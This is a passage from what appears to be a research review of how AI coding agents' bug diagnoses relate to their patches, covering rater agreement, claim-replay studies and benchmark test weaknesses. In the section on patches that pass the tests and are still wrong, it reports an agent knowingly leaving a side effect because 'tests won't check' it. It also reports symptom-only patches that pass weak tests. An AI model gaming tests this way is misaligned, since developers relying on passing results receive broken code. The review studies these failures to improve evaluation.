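Wang and colleagues also sorted the 57 symptom fixes into nine types. In the most common type (20 cases), the patch added a guard at the point of the crash but left the bad data that caused it. Other patches replaced a bad value with a harmless one (8 cases) or blocked only the kind of input that had exposed the bug (3 cases). *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes similar patches for operating-system kernel crashes. Some returned early to avoid the failing check, and others silently substituted a valid value where the code should have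 reported an error.

### How far the raters agreed

Wang and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa and raw agreement, which is the average share of items on which two raters gave the same label. The last two columns below are recalculated from their figures.

| Label | Agent | Share of ratings that are positive | Raw agreement | Published kappa | Kappa, two categories | Kappa, missing patches as a third category |
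|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause fix | Codex | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| | Kumushi | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Unrelated changes | Codex | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | Kumushi | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The published kappas for root-cause fixes are higher than the values the standard two-category formula gives. If a share *p* of the ratings is positive, the expected chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For Codex, *p* is 0.75, so chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. With an observed agreement of 0.81, kappa is (0.81 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.49.

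The likely reason is that the calculation counted missing patches as agreement. Wang and colleagues calculated agreement over the 161 bugs for which at least one agent had a plausible patch, with abstentions as a separate category, but they excluded missing patches from the share of positive ratings. Codex had no plausible patch for 8 of these bugs, and Kumushi had none for 9. If these count as abstentions, all three raters automatically agree on them, and the formula gives values within 0.01 of all four published kappas. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they did this. If they did, the published values overstate agreement on real patches. Without the missing patches, kappa for root-cause fixes is about 0.47 for both agents.

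Wang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to prevalence, because most patches are root-cause fixes and raters would often agree by chance. This explains part of it, since the same raw agreement on evenly split labels would give kappas of 0.62 and 0.72. But prevalence can't explain why Codex's kappa is lower for root-cause fixes than for unrelated changes, because shares of 0.75 and 0.25 are equally unbalanced and give the same expected chance agreement.

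The raters also disagreed fairly often. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If no rater abstained on an existing patch, the raw agreement implies split votes on about 46 of Codex's patches and 34 of Kumushi's. That totals about 80 of the 305 patches, more than the 57 that received the symptom label. A metric that contradicts the majority on a patch with a split vote may still agree with a competent rater.

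There is no agreement figure for the root causes the raters identified. Two raters could both call a patch a root-cause fix while having different causes in mind.

### Twelve short fixes that no agent found

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for symptom patches among failed repairs instead of plausible ones. In the 12 unsolved tasks mentioned earlier, the best agent always found the right file but never fixed the bug. These tasks are among the 55 that no agent solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and each has a developer fix of at most ten lines. Human annotators had estimated that four of the 12 would take less than 15 minutes to fix and the other eight less than an hour.

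For each task, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best-performing agents' patches with the developer fix. They attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement, meaning that the agent patched the symptom or misjudged the scope of the fix. In another task, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in the last, it used the wrong commands for formatting mathematical text.

Their main example, matplotlib-23476, comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Matplotlib records each figure's resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On some high-resolution screens, it doubles this value for display and keeps the original separately. When a user saves the figure with `pickle`, Python's tool for storing objects, the function `__getstate__` saves the doubled value. Matplotlib then doubles it again when the user loads the figure, so a resolution of 200 becomes 400, then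 800, and so on.

Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.5.3 (Aug 10, 2022)* (2022) lists the developer fix as "FIX: reset to original DPI in getstate". The fix uses three lines to restore the original DPI before the figure is saved. The best agent found the file that needed this change and identified that the DPI was doubling. But over 61 steps, it edited four other files in the display code to try to stop the doubling there, and its patch failed the tests.

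It's unclear whether this patch matches the agent's diagnosis, because the published account describes what the agent understood but not which part of the code it blamed. The pair is matched if the agent blamed the display code and mismatched if it blamed the saving step.

Mehtiyev and Assunção did the labelling themselves and report no measure of agreement. The label "symptom" also fits some of the ten cases poorly. In one, the agent apparently followed a fix suggested in the issue, while the developers redesigned the code. The tests may also have contributed to some failures. On average, a patch for one of the 12 tasks had to make 2.42 failing tests pass, compared with 1.24 for 25 similarly short tasks that every agent solved. This difference was not significant among the very shortest fixes. The 12 tasks were chosen because every agent failed them, so they can't show how often agents patch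 symptoms in general.

### Finer labels for faulty patches

The label "symptom fix" doesn't distinguish between patches that leave out a necessary change, add an unnecessary one or get a detail wrong. Cai and colleagues developed a finer scheme from patches that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for bugs in Defects4J. Two annotators with three to five years' experience of Java compared 812 sampled patches with the developer fixes. They found faults in 590 (72.7%), which Cai and colleagues call "repair hallucinations". The table shows the five categories most relevant to diagnosis–fix mismatches.

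| Category | What the patch does | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect causal localization | Changes code that did not cause the bug | 271 |
| Incorrect repair strategy | Changes relevant code in a fundamentally wrong way | 109 |
| Partial semantic repair | Makes only some of the necessary changes | 52 |
| Incorrect boundary check | Changes the right place but uses the wrong condition | 20 |
| Extraneous conditional logic | Adds conditions or special cases that the fix did not need | 14 |

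Of the other 124 faulty patches, 90 did not compile. About 16% of all the faulty patches passed every developer-written test.

The last three categories resemble the ways a patch can depart from a diagnosis. In JacksonDatabind-3, the developers corrected the handling of missing values in two places, but Claude corrected only one. In Closure-19, the developers added one special case, and GPT-5 added a second. In Closure-113, they broadened a condition, while Claude removed it entirely. To label mismatches, annotators could keep these categories but compare each patch with the system's diagnosis instead of the developer fix. If Claude's diagnosis of JacksonDatabind-3 had mentioned only the place it corrected, its patch would have matched the diagnosis even though the repair was incomplete.

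The annotators' Cohen's kappa on these labels was 0.82, much higher than the Kumushi raters'. The annotators judged patches against the developer fix, which probably made the task easier but may also have led them to mark some valid alternatives as faulty. Kappa may also have been raised by the labeling process, in which the annotators first described each fault in their own words and the researchers merged similar descriptions into categories before measuring agreement. Some patches may appear in the sample more than once, because in one of the study's tasks, each test that a model wrote counted as a separate case even when several tests shared a patch.

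Another approach is to ask several separate questions about each patch. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) does this for patches meant to stop users from reaching data or functions they shouldn't. A language model labelled 810 failed patches for faults in position, content, mechanism and coverage. Three PhD students independently labelled 108 of them using the same written rules, and their majority vote matched the model on 416 of 432 judgements (kappa 0.926). The rules therefore gave repeatable results on patches that had already failed, but these figures don't measure how often the students agreed with one another.

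### Does better understanding lead to better fixes?

Cai and colleagues also tested whether models that understand a bug better repair it more often. Along with a patch, each model had to identify the tests that expose the bug, predict which lines those tests would run, or write new tests for the bug.

Models did better on these tasks when their patches passed the developer-written tests. For example, GPT-5's average F1 score for identifying the relevant tests was 0.61 when its patch passed and 0.21 when it failed. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was smaller for predicting executed lines, where the scores were 0.87 for patches that passed and 0.75 for those that compiled but failed tests.

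The pattern had many exceptions. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the new tests written alongside passing patches were invalid, and 26% to 43% of those written alongside failing patches were valid. The pattern could also arise because some bugs are easier to understand and to repair.

GPT-5's patches passed for 26.3% of bugs when the prompt gave it only the faulty functions, and for 55.9% when the prompt also asked it to predict executed lines. However, the second prompt also included the tests that expose the bug, so the improvement may have come from that extra information.

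None of these tasks requires the model to state a cause, so the results don't show whether a patch follows its diagnosis. The annotators agreed less about faults in the models' understanding, with a kappa of 0.49. This suggests that reasoning is harder to label consistently than code, although the annotators judged predicted lines and new tests, not written explanations.

### Adding the agent's own diagnosis

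To turn these patch labels into pair labels, researchers would need to collect the diagnosis that the same system gave for each patch and have raters judge whether the patch follows it. A patch label can't replace this judgement. Two of Codex's patches in the Kumushi study are symptom fixes, but only one appears to match its diagnosis.

The first concerns libxml2, a library for reading XML files. After an error, one function points the reading position at an empty string. Another function then moves the position back by one, to before the start of that string, and the program crashes when it reads from there. Codex never examined the function that sets up the empty string. It treated the bug as a mistake in end-of-file handling and added checks for that state. Its patch followed its diagnosis, so this is a matched pair with a false diagnosis. Kumushi edited the same line but prevented the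 position from moving back too far, which counted as a root-cause fix.

The second concerns libsndfile, a library for audio files. Its decoder assumes the data in each block divides evenly into groups of a fixed size. A malformed file can break this assumption and make the decoder run past the end of its memory buffer. Codex correctly stated that the program should check for even division. After reading more code, it abandoned that check and made the decoder skip writes beyond the end of the buffer. This patch is a mismatch with its earlier statement.

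The libsndfile case also shows why a dataset needs a rule for which statement counts as the diagnosis. Codex stated the correct check partway through its work, but if its final message had described only the limit on writes, that message would have matched the patch. Researchers therefore need to save the full record of the agent's work and decide in advance whether to label the final explanation, earlier statements or both.

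The Kumushi raters' written justifications could provide some pairs without a new diagnosis from the agent. Each justification refers to the root cause the rater identified, so pairing it with the patch gives a human diagnosis and an AI fix. A root-cause fix would roughly correspond to a matched pair, and a symptom fix to a mismatched one. These pairs could test whether a metric detects patches that don't address a correctly stated cause, but they would contain few false diagnoses and none written by an agent.

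Shi and colleagues ask an agent to name the faulty lines and then write its own repair. If the repair passes the tests, they already keep the named lines, the causal explanation and the patch for people to review, so the reviewers could also record whether the patch follows the explanation. Mismatches would probably be rarer than in ordinary use, though, because the instructions encourage the agent to fix the cause it has identified, and the system discards repairs that fail the tests.

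## False claims traced to patch defects and checked by replaying the agent

While working on a patch, an agent may write hundreds of statements about how the code works, what the task requires and how a change would help. Its final message covers only a few of them. Bouzenia and Pradel compared such statements with the agent's next action. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether such statements were true, then traced defects in failed patches back to false statements and replayed the agent with a statement corrected. Both sets of labels are close to labels of diagnosis–fix mismatches, but neither records the mismatches directly.

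### Thoughts compared with the next action

Bouzenia and Pradel sampled 40 runs from each of three agents: RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. They split the 120 runs into 2,822 iterations, each consisting of a thought in ordinary language, an action such as a search or an edit, and its result. For example, a step is aligned if the thought is about inspecting the uses of a function and the agent searches for that function, and misaligned if the thought calls for the tests relevant to the bug and the agent runs unrelated ones.

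Some members of the research team labelled the data and discussed unclear cases with the others. The team mentions checking agreement between annotators but gives no figure.

| Agent | Mean iterations per run | Misaligned steps, all runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 29 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

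Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that misalignment is rare but strongly associated with failure. The evidence for the association is weak because the rates imply only about 65 misaligned steps in total. AutoCodeRover's successful runs contain about 60 steps in total, so even a rate of 4.8% would have produced only about three misaligned steps. For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs had a misaligned step, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. But the failed runs averaged 40 iterations and the successful runs 22. If 1.4% of steps were misaligned in both groups, about 43% of the longer runs and 27% of the shorter ones would contain at least one, so length alone could explain much of the gap.

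The labels have limited use for testing a consistency metric. A program that never flagged anything would be right on about 98% of the steps. Only about 23% of the agents' actions proposed or wrote a fix, so most labels concern reading, searching and testing.

### From 76,537 claims to a single defect

Wang, Huang and colleagues worked backwards from the finished patch. They ran a simple coding agent, mini-swe-agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. They ran each task with four models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen. All four have publicly available weights and output their full chain of thought, which commercial providers usually hide. Of the 400 runs, 212 solved their task and 188 did not. The sample includes only tasks on which all four models finished normally and submitted a patch.

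GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, listed the claims in each of the 28,001 steps, with a supporting quotation for each claim. It did not see the developer fix or the test results, so it could not use hindsight to choose claims. It found 76,537 claims, or about 191 per run, and the quoted passages make up 18.5% of the chain of thought.

An assessing agent, built on the same model, then checked every claim against the original code, the task description and the documentation of any libraries involved. It did not see the patch or the test results either. It judged 62,587 claims supported and 8,540 refuted, and left 5,410 unresolved. The researchers checked the 896 refuted claims in a sample of 40 runs by hand and confirmed that 773 (86.3%) were false. Applying that rate to all the refuted claims gives an estimated 9.6% of claims that were false. The true share could be higher, because nobody searched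 systematically for false claims that the assessing agent had accepted.

For the 188 failed runs, two of the researchers then did the following by hand:

1. They wrote a *corrective patch*, an edit on top of the agent's patch that made all the benchmark's tests pass and met the requirements in the task description. The edit shows what was wrong with the original patch.
2. They read the run's entire chain of thought for false claims related to those defects, including claims that the assessing agent had missed. A *key faulty claim* is one whose correction would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect.
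3. For each key faulty claim, they marked the targeted fix, the part of the corrective patch that addresses it.
4. They replayed the run up to the moment before submission, sent the agent a message correcting that one claim, and asked it to revise and resubmit its patch.
5. They compared the revision with the targeted fix to decide whether it repaired the same defect, even if by different code. They also ran the benchmark's tests on it.

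Some earlier replay methods restart the agent at the step where the error occurs. Wang, Huang and colleagues instead restarted it just before submission, because a false claim often appears before the patch is complete. An agent restarted at the false claim might write an entirely different patch, which would be hard to compare with the targeted fix.

One replay concerned Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, and its support for the Linux firewall `iptables`, which keeps its rules in lists called chains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that whenever a check for a rule fails, Ansible must also check whether the chain exists. This is necessary only for user-created chains, since the built-in ones always exist. After the correction, the agent changed its patch to skip the extra check for built-in chains, and the patch solved the task.

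The table gives the results of correcting one claim at a time.

| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a key faulty claim | Key faulty claims | Defect repaired | More tests passed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 44 | 61 | 47 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36 | 24 | 34 | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56 | 32 | 47 | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39 | 27 | 40 | 40 | 7 | 3 |
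| All | 188 | 127 (67.6%) | 182 | 162 (89.0%) | 34 (18.7%) | 21 (11.5%) |

The agents' median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for their median original patch. Correcting all of a run's key faulty claims in one message solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks, only slightly more than correcting them separately.

Few of the key faulty claims are diagnoses in the strict sense. Wang, Huang and colleagues sorted all claims into four types, and the one closest to a diagnosis covers where the existing code falls short, including which code causes a bug. This type accounts for only 2.3% of all claims and 2 of the 182 key faulty ones. Of the other key faulty claims, 69 misdescribe the existing code, 61 get the requirements wrong and 50 wrongly assert that some mechanism will do what is needed. These errors can lead to a bad diagnosis or a bad fix, but counting them doesn't show how often an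 agent blames the wrong code.

### Repairs that the tests did not register

The replays also provide a direct check on the benchmark's tests, because a person judged whether each revision repaired the defect and the tests ran on the same code. In 129 of the 162 replays that repaired the defect, the test results did not improve.

Suppose a metric reports a repair whenever more tests pass. The "positive" here is a repaired defect, not a mismatched pair.

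| | Defect repaired | Defect not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| More tests passed | 33 | 1 |
| No more tests passed | 129 | 19 |

The metric has a precision of 0.97, a recall of only 0.20 and an MCC of 0.12. An improvement in the test results is good evidence of a repair, but the lack of one is almost uninformative. Of the replays without an improvement, 87% had repaired the defect, compared with 89% of all replays.

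Repairing a defect can leave the test results unchanged, partly because the tests never exercise the repaired behaviour. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags in the forum software NodeBB for privileged users. When deciding whether the comparison should be case-sensitive, it settled on "Probably exact." NodeBB converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag `locked`. No test covered this case, so repairing the defect did not change the results.

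In other replays, a second defect kept the same tests failing. On average, the targeted fixes account for 40.1% of the lines in a run's corrective patch, so most of these patches had other faults. Wang, Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the 129 unregistered repairs each explanation accounts for, and the number can't be read as a count of gaps in the tests. However, in nine runs with several key faulty claims, correcting just one solved the task, which suggests that the tests did not cover the defects linked to the others.

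### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The same gaps let faulty patches count as successes. In one of the 212 solved runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a missing array method to the web browser qutebrowser, but the method also appeared when a program looped over an array. The model left this side effect in place because "tests won't check" for it.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then compared each patch with the developer fix using PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model writes tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found differences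 in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%), of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

One of these patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected points with real coordinates and raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. This happened because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true whatever the input. The developer fix explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the false error but also lets SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. This symptom patch passed every test the benchmark ran.

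Other groups have written additional tests for the same benchmark. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weak test in Seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, but the test only covered rows in which both the x and y values were missing. An agent's patch passed this test and then produced an error when only one value was missing. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in the web framework Django. The tests check the output of a text-escaping function but never run the code that turns web addresses into links, so a patch can pass without a change that the link code needs.

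In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model write subtly wrong versions of each developer fix and then write tests to reject them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

| Source | Passing patches examined | Check | Patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 | All developer tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 | Same behaviour as the developer fix | 260 (29.6%) |
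| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, from 26 tasks with weak tests | Additional tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |

These percentages measure different things. The 584 patches all come from tasks already known to have weak tests, so their rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The rate also depends heavily on which tests are used. On the same 11,041 patches, the UTBoost tests rejected 105, about 1%, while the SWE-ABS tests rejected almost 20%.

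A rejected patch is not always wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the developer fix. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recommend keeping such undecided cases as a separate label, because the patch may differ in behaviour that the task never specified. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their own new tests were too strict in 53 of 500 tasks because they required incidental details of the developer fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the figure of 2,184. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers it to 1,683, or 15.2%.

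Strict or badly specified tests also matter for the replay study. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading. Wang, Huang and colleagues required every corrective patch to pass all the tests. If a test checked for something the task never mentioned, they would have had to treat a reasonable patch as defective and look for a false claim behind a defect that did not exist. This could account for some of the 61 failed runs in which they found no key faulty claim. Some of the 212 solved runs probably also contain defects that nobody traced, because the original tests can miss them. On 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the strengthened tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered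 agents' scores by an average of 16.46 percentage points.

Writing a test from the agent's diagnosis, as suggested for the web shop, would make the test depend on what the agent said, but model-written tests are often poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Wu and colleagues review SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 tasks that runs generated tests on many patches for the same bug. With the best setup, the tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the developer fix in 59.29% of tasks, but they also sorted every sampled patch correctly in only 9.21%. The patches were labeled correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' official tests, which have the weaknesses described above, and a single misjudged patch was enough to fail a task. Even so, a test that reproduces the bug may not detect a patch that carries out the diagnosis badly.

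### Why a count of false claims is a poor metric

A metric that used the claim labels to flag any run containing a false claim would predict failure barely better than chance, with an MCC of 0.08. It would flag 186 of the 188 failed runs (recall 0.99) but also 205 of the 212 solved ones (specificity 0.03).

The number of false claims in a run is a weak indicator of whether the run failed. Failed runs contain 25.2 false claims on average and solved runs 17.9, but mainly because agents write more claims of every kind when they fail. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both solved their tasks. The share of claims that are false is only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs, depending on the model. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others did not, the difference was 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

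The assessing agent does better at finding the particular claims that led to defects. It refuted 150 of the 182 key faulty claims, a recall of 82.4%. But it refuted 4,741 claims in total across the failed runs, so a developer checking them all would read about 32 for each one linked to a defect, a precision of 3.2%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest ranking the flagged claims by whether later evidence led the agent to revise them and whether the final patch still relies on them. Checking the second criterion means comparing a statement with a patch, which is what a consistency metric does. A reliable metric could therefore make the claim labels more useful, but the labels alone aren't enough to determine whether a metric is reliable.

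### How reliable the labels are

Two researchers agreed closely in the early stages of the study. Their kappa was 0.937 for extracting and classifying claims, based on 143 claims from 10 steps, and 0.877 for identifying false claims, based on 45 false claims from two runs. Each then checked a separate, larger sample alone. These later checks measure how often a person accepted the model's output, but not how often two people would have agreed.

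There is no agreement figure for tracing claims to defects. The researchers divided the failed runs between them, and the one who identified a key faulty claim also judged whether the replay had repaired its defect. They had to make difficult decisions about what the defects were, which false claim was responsible, and whether a differently written revision did the same job as the targeted fix. The average failed run contains about 25 flagged claims. A researcher who already knows the defect may find one that seems to explain it, and a second researcher might choose another or none.

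The replay partly tests these choices, since a correction unrelated to the defect would be unlikely to lead to its repair. Wang, Huang and colleagues go further and take the 89.0% as confirming that the claims caused the defects. But the correction gives the agent information directly relevant to the defect, so the agent might repair it even if the original claim did not cause it. The two newer models repaired the defect in all 74 of their replays, compared with 88 of 108 for the two older ones, a difference that may reflect how well each model follows corrections.

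The study includes no control replays, which would help to separate these explanations. The researchers could ask the agent to recheck its patch without saying what was wrong, or they could correct a false claim that they had not linked to any defect. If the agent often repaired the same defect anyway, the link would be weaker than 89.0% suggests.

### False claims and patches that depart from them

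A key faulty claim usually indicates a different problem from a diagnosis–fix mismatch. In the NodeBB task, the agent decided that tags should match exactly, and its patch compared them exactly. The claim is false, but the patch follows it, so the diagnosis and fix are matched, as in the Lang-12 repair in the MetaReJ set.

Such cases could help test whether a metric wrongly flags matched pairs whose claim is false. Someone would first have to confirm that each patch carries out its claim, because the researchers recorded only that correcting the claim would give the agent a chance to avoid the defect.

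The 61 failed runs without a key faulty claim include clearer mismatches. In one run on Open Library, an online book catalogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move a group of functions that update the search index into a new file, and it listed `solr_update` among them. It deleted `solr_update` from the old file and wrote code to import it from the new one, but never added the function to the new file, so two test files failed to load. The plan was sound but the patch left out part of it, so this pair belongs in the upper right cell of the web shop table. A location-overlap metric would probably miss the problem because the agent edited both files involved in its plan.

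Another of the 61 is harder to classify. In a task for the music server Navidrome, Qwen3.6 assembled its final patch by hand and gave the length of a new file as 77 lines when it was 81. This cut the submitted file short, so the program no longer compiled, although the complete file had compiled in the agent's workspace. The submitted patch is missing part of the agent's intended change, but because of a clerical error in assembling it. A dataset needs a rule for such cases, which would be easy to identify by comparing the reasoning with both the workspace and the submitted patch.

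Wang, Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the 61 runs contain a mismatch. Some of these runs may have failed because of errors the reasoning never mentioned, and others because of flawed tests. Mismatches could also occur in the other 127 failed runs, where key faulty claims explain only part of the corrective patch. The number of mismatched patches could therefore be lower or higher than 61.

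The 76,537 claims would not be enough to find diagnosis–fix mismatches. The extraction deliberately left out what the agent intended to edit and what it said about its own new code, because such statements can't be checked against the original repository. Annotators labeling mismatches would have to extract these statements too, including the plan to move `solr_update`. Wang, Huang and colleagues propose checking each block of changed lines against the reasoning, which would be needed to catch the altered log format in the web shop. They also propose tracing each conclusion forward to the patch to expose omissions and contradictions.

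In the PatchDiff study, Wang, Pradel and Liu used a similar procedure to compare agent patches with developer fixes. They broke each patch into its smallest changes in behaviour and paired those that served the same purpose. Of the 77 agent patches they inspected, 21 behaved differently from the developer fix because the agent added a change, 4 because it left one out, and 36 because it implemented the same change differently. The other 16 had no change in common with the developer fix. Annotators could use the same procedure to compare a patch with the agent's stated plan, labelling changes that the agent added, left out or implemented differently. One researcher did most of the original labelling, with no measure of agreement between annotators, so a new dataset would need to test how consistently several people can apply the labels.

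The replays may already contain a small set of usable pairs. Each correcting message explains what the agent had misunderstood, and the researchers recorded whether the revised patch repaired the related defect. It did in 162 cases. In the other 20, the agent often left the faulty code alone, or tried to follow the correction and got it wrong. In one, the researchers told Qwen3.6 that a certain kind of object has a method called `dict()`, and it passed the object to Python's built-in `dict` function instead of calling the method. Each message and its revised patch form a pair with a true, human-written diagnosis and a label for whether the agent acted on it. Twenty negative cases are too few to measure a metric precisely, and the labels do not cover unrelated edits in the revision. But the labels record whether a patch carried out a stated correction, which is closer to a consistency label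 than whether the agent's original claim was true.

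## Injected bugs and marked fault locations as ground truth

In the datasets described so far, people had to work out the cause of each bug after the program failed, and they did not always agree. Researchers can avoid this by *injecting* a bug into a correct program. If they change `>=` to `>` on line 40, they know that line 40 is at fault and that changing it back removes the bug. Other fixes may also work, and the record doesn't include an explanation of why the program fails.

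### How to plant a bug and check it

Software testers have long injected bugs to find out whether a set of tests would catch them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses injection to test models that repair code. Its pipeline needs a programming task, a correct solution and tests, and it works as follows:

1. As an optional first check, the pipeline runs the tests on the correct solution and records which lines they execute. It rules out lines that no test reaches, because no test could reveal a bug there. A language model can write extra tests for such tasks, and the pipeline keeps those that the correct solution passes in repeated runs.
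2. The pipeline picks at random a type of edit (inserting, deleting or replacing a line), a category of defect, such as a wrong assignment or a missing check, and a group of lines that the edit may touch.
3. A language model changes one of those lines to create a bug of the chosen category.
4. The pipeline runs the tests and keeps the bug only if the program now fails. It stores the edit, which also gives the fix in reverse.
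5. It combines up to four bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one should not change what the others need.

Step 4 ensures that the tests detect each bug. The coverage check in step 1 can't ensure this, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

The researchers first tried simple mechanical changes, such as swapping one comparison operator for another. In that pilot, leading models scored at least 90% on both measures, which left little difference between them to study. A language model can instead read the task description and invent a mistake that a programmer might make.

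Bugs that span several adjacent lines need a further check. Suppose a model rewrites two lines of a working function, but only the first change breaks it. The record would then mark both lines as faulty, and a model that repaired only the first could be credited with fixing both. The pipeline therefore tries every partial repair, restoring some but not all of the altered lines, and keeps the bug only if the tests still fail each time.

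A block of four lines has 14 partial repairs, but a block of 30 has more than a billion. For its longest blocks, which come from real code repositories, the pipeline restores only one line at a time. It would not detect that restoring just two lines of a ten-line bug removes the bug, so some of these records may include lines that are not at fault.

The pipeline produced two sets. The first has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, after the researchers removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. The second has 484 programs with multi-line bugs, 228 of them from real repositories.

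### Precision and recall for edits

A test suite gives the same verdict on a one-line repair and a complete rewrite. It also gives the same verdict on a model that repairs three of four bugs and one that repairs none. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* therefore adds two scores. For a program with *k* bugs,

recall = (*F*₁ + … + *F*ₖ) / *k*

precision = (*F*₁*n*₁ + … + *F*ₖ*n*ₖ) / *m*

where *nᵢ* is the number of lines in the recorded fix for bug *i*, *m* is the number of lines the model edited, and *Fᵢ* is 1 if the model repaired bug *i* and 0 if it did not.

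To find *Fᵢ*, the pipeline looks for the part of the model's patch that corresponds to bug *i*. It then combines this part with the recorded fixes for all the other bugs and runs the tests on the resulting program, so a mistake in one repair doesn't affect the verdict on the others.

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model rewrites ten lines and removes both. Its recall is 2/2 = 1, but its precision is 2/10 = 0.2. If it had edited one line and removed one bug, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5, and the program would still fail its tests.

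A correct repair may need a few more lines than the recorded fix, so the published precision scores replace *nᵢ* with the number of lines the model's own repair needs. This number can exceed the recorded fix by up to two lines for single-line bugs and one line for multi-line bugs. The pipeline finds it by testing smaller pieces of the model's edit.

The table gives the results for single-line bugs, in percent. The prompt told every model to make as few changes as possible.

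| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.6 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Grok Code Fast | 54.6 | 66.5 | 58.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7 | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
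| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking passed the tests most often but had the second-lowest precision. Removing the easy programs lowered every model's precision by 6 to 11 points without changing their ranking. Pass rate was also a poor guide to precision for newer models on multi-line bugs. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and precision of 77.8%.

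Low precision indicates that a patch changes code beyond the known fault, which is one way a patch can depart from a diagnosis. However, the score compares the patch only with the recorded fix, not with any text the model wrote. If a model writes a plan to replace a whole function and then does so, precision is low even though the patch matches the plan.

The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Ratings of how targeted each patch was, given by programmers with more than five years of Python experience, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with precision. Recall is less reliable for unusual repairs. The researchers inspected patches that passed the tests but had an imperfect score, and 16.5% of these had a recall below 1. In 70% of that group, the repair was correct, but the model had restructured the code so much that the pipeline could not match its edits to the recorded fix. In another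 20%, the model found a different fix that was just as small. The location of an injected bug therefore doesn't identify every place where the bug could be validly repaired.

The tests are more trustworthy here than in the SWE-bench studies, where stronger tests rejected up to a fifth of passing patches. The researchers submitted 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution to LeetCode, a programming site that runs a fuller set of hidden tests, and it rejected four. The number is probably low because each model started from a nearly correct program and had fewer opportunities to introduce errors. But this check covered only single-line bugs in contest problems, so the rejection rate may be higher for code from real repositories.

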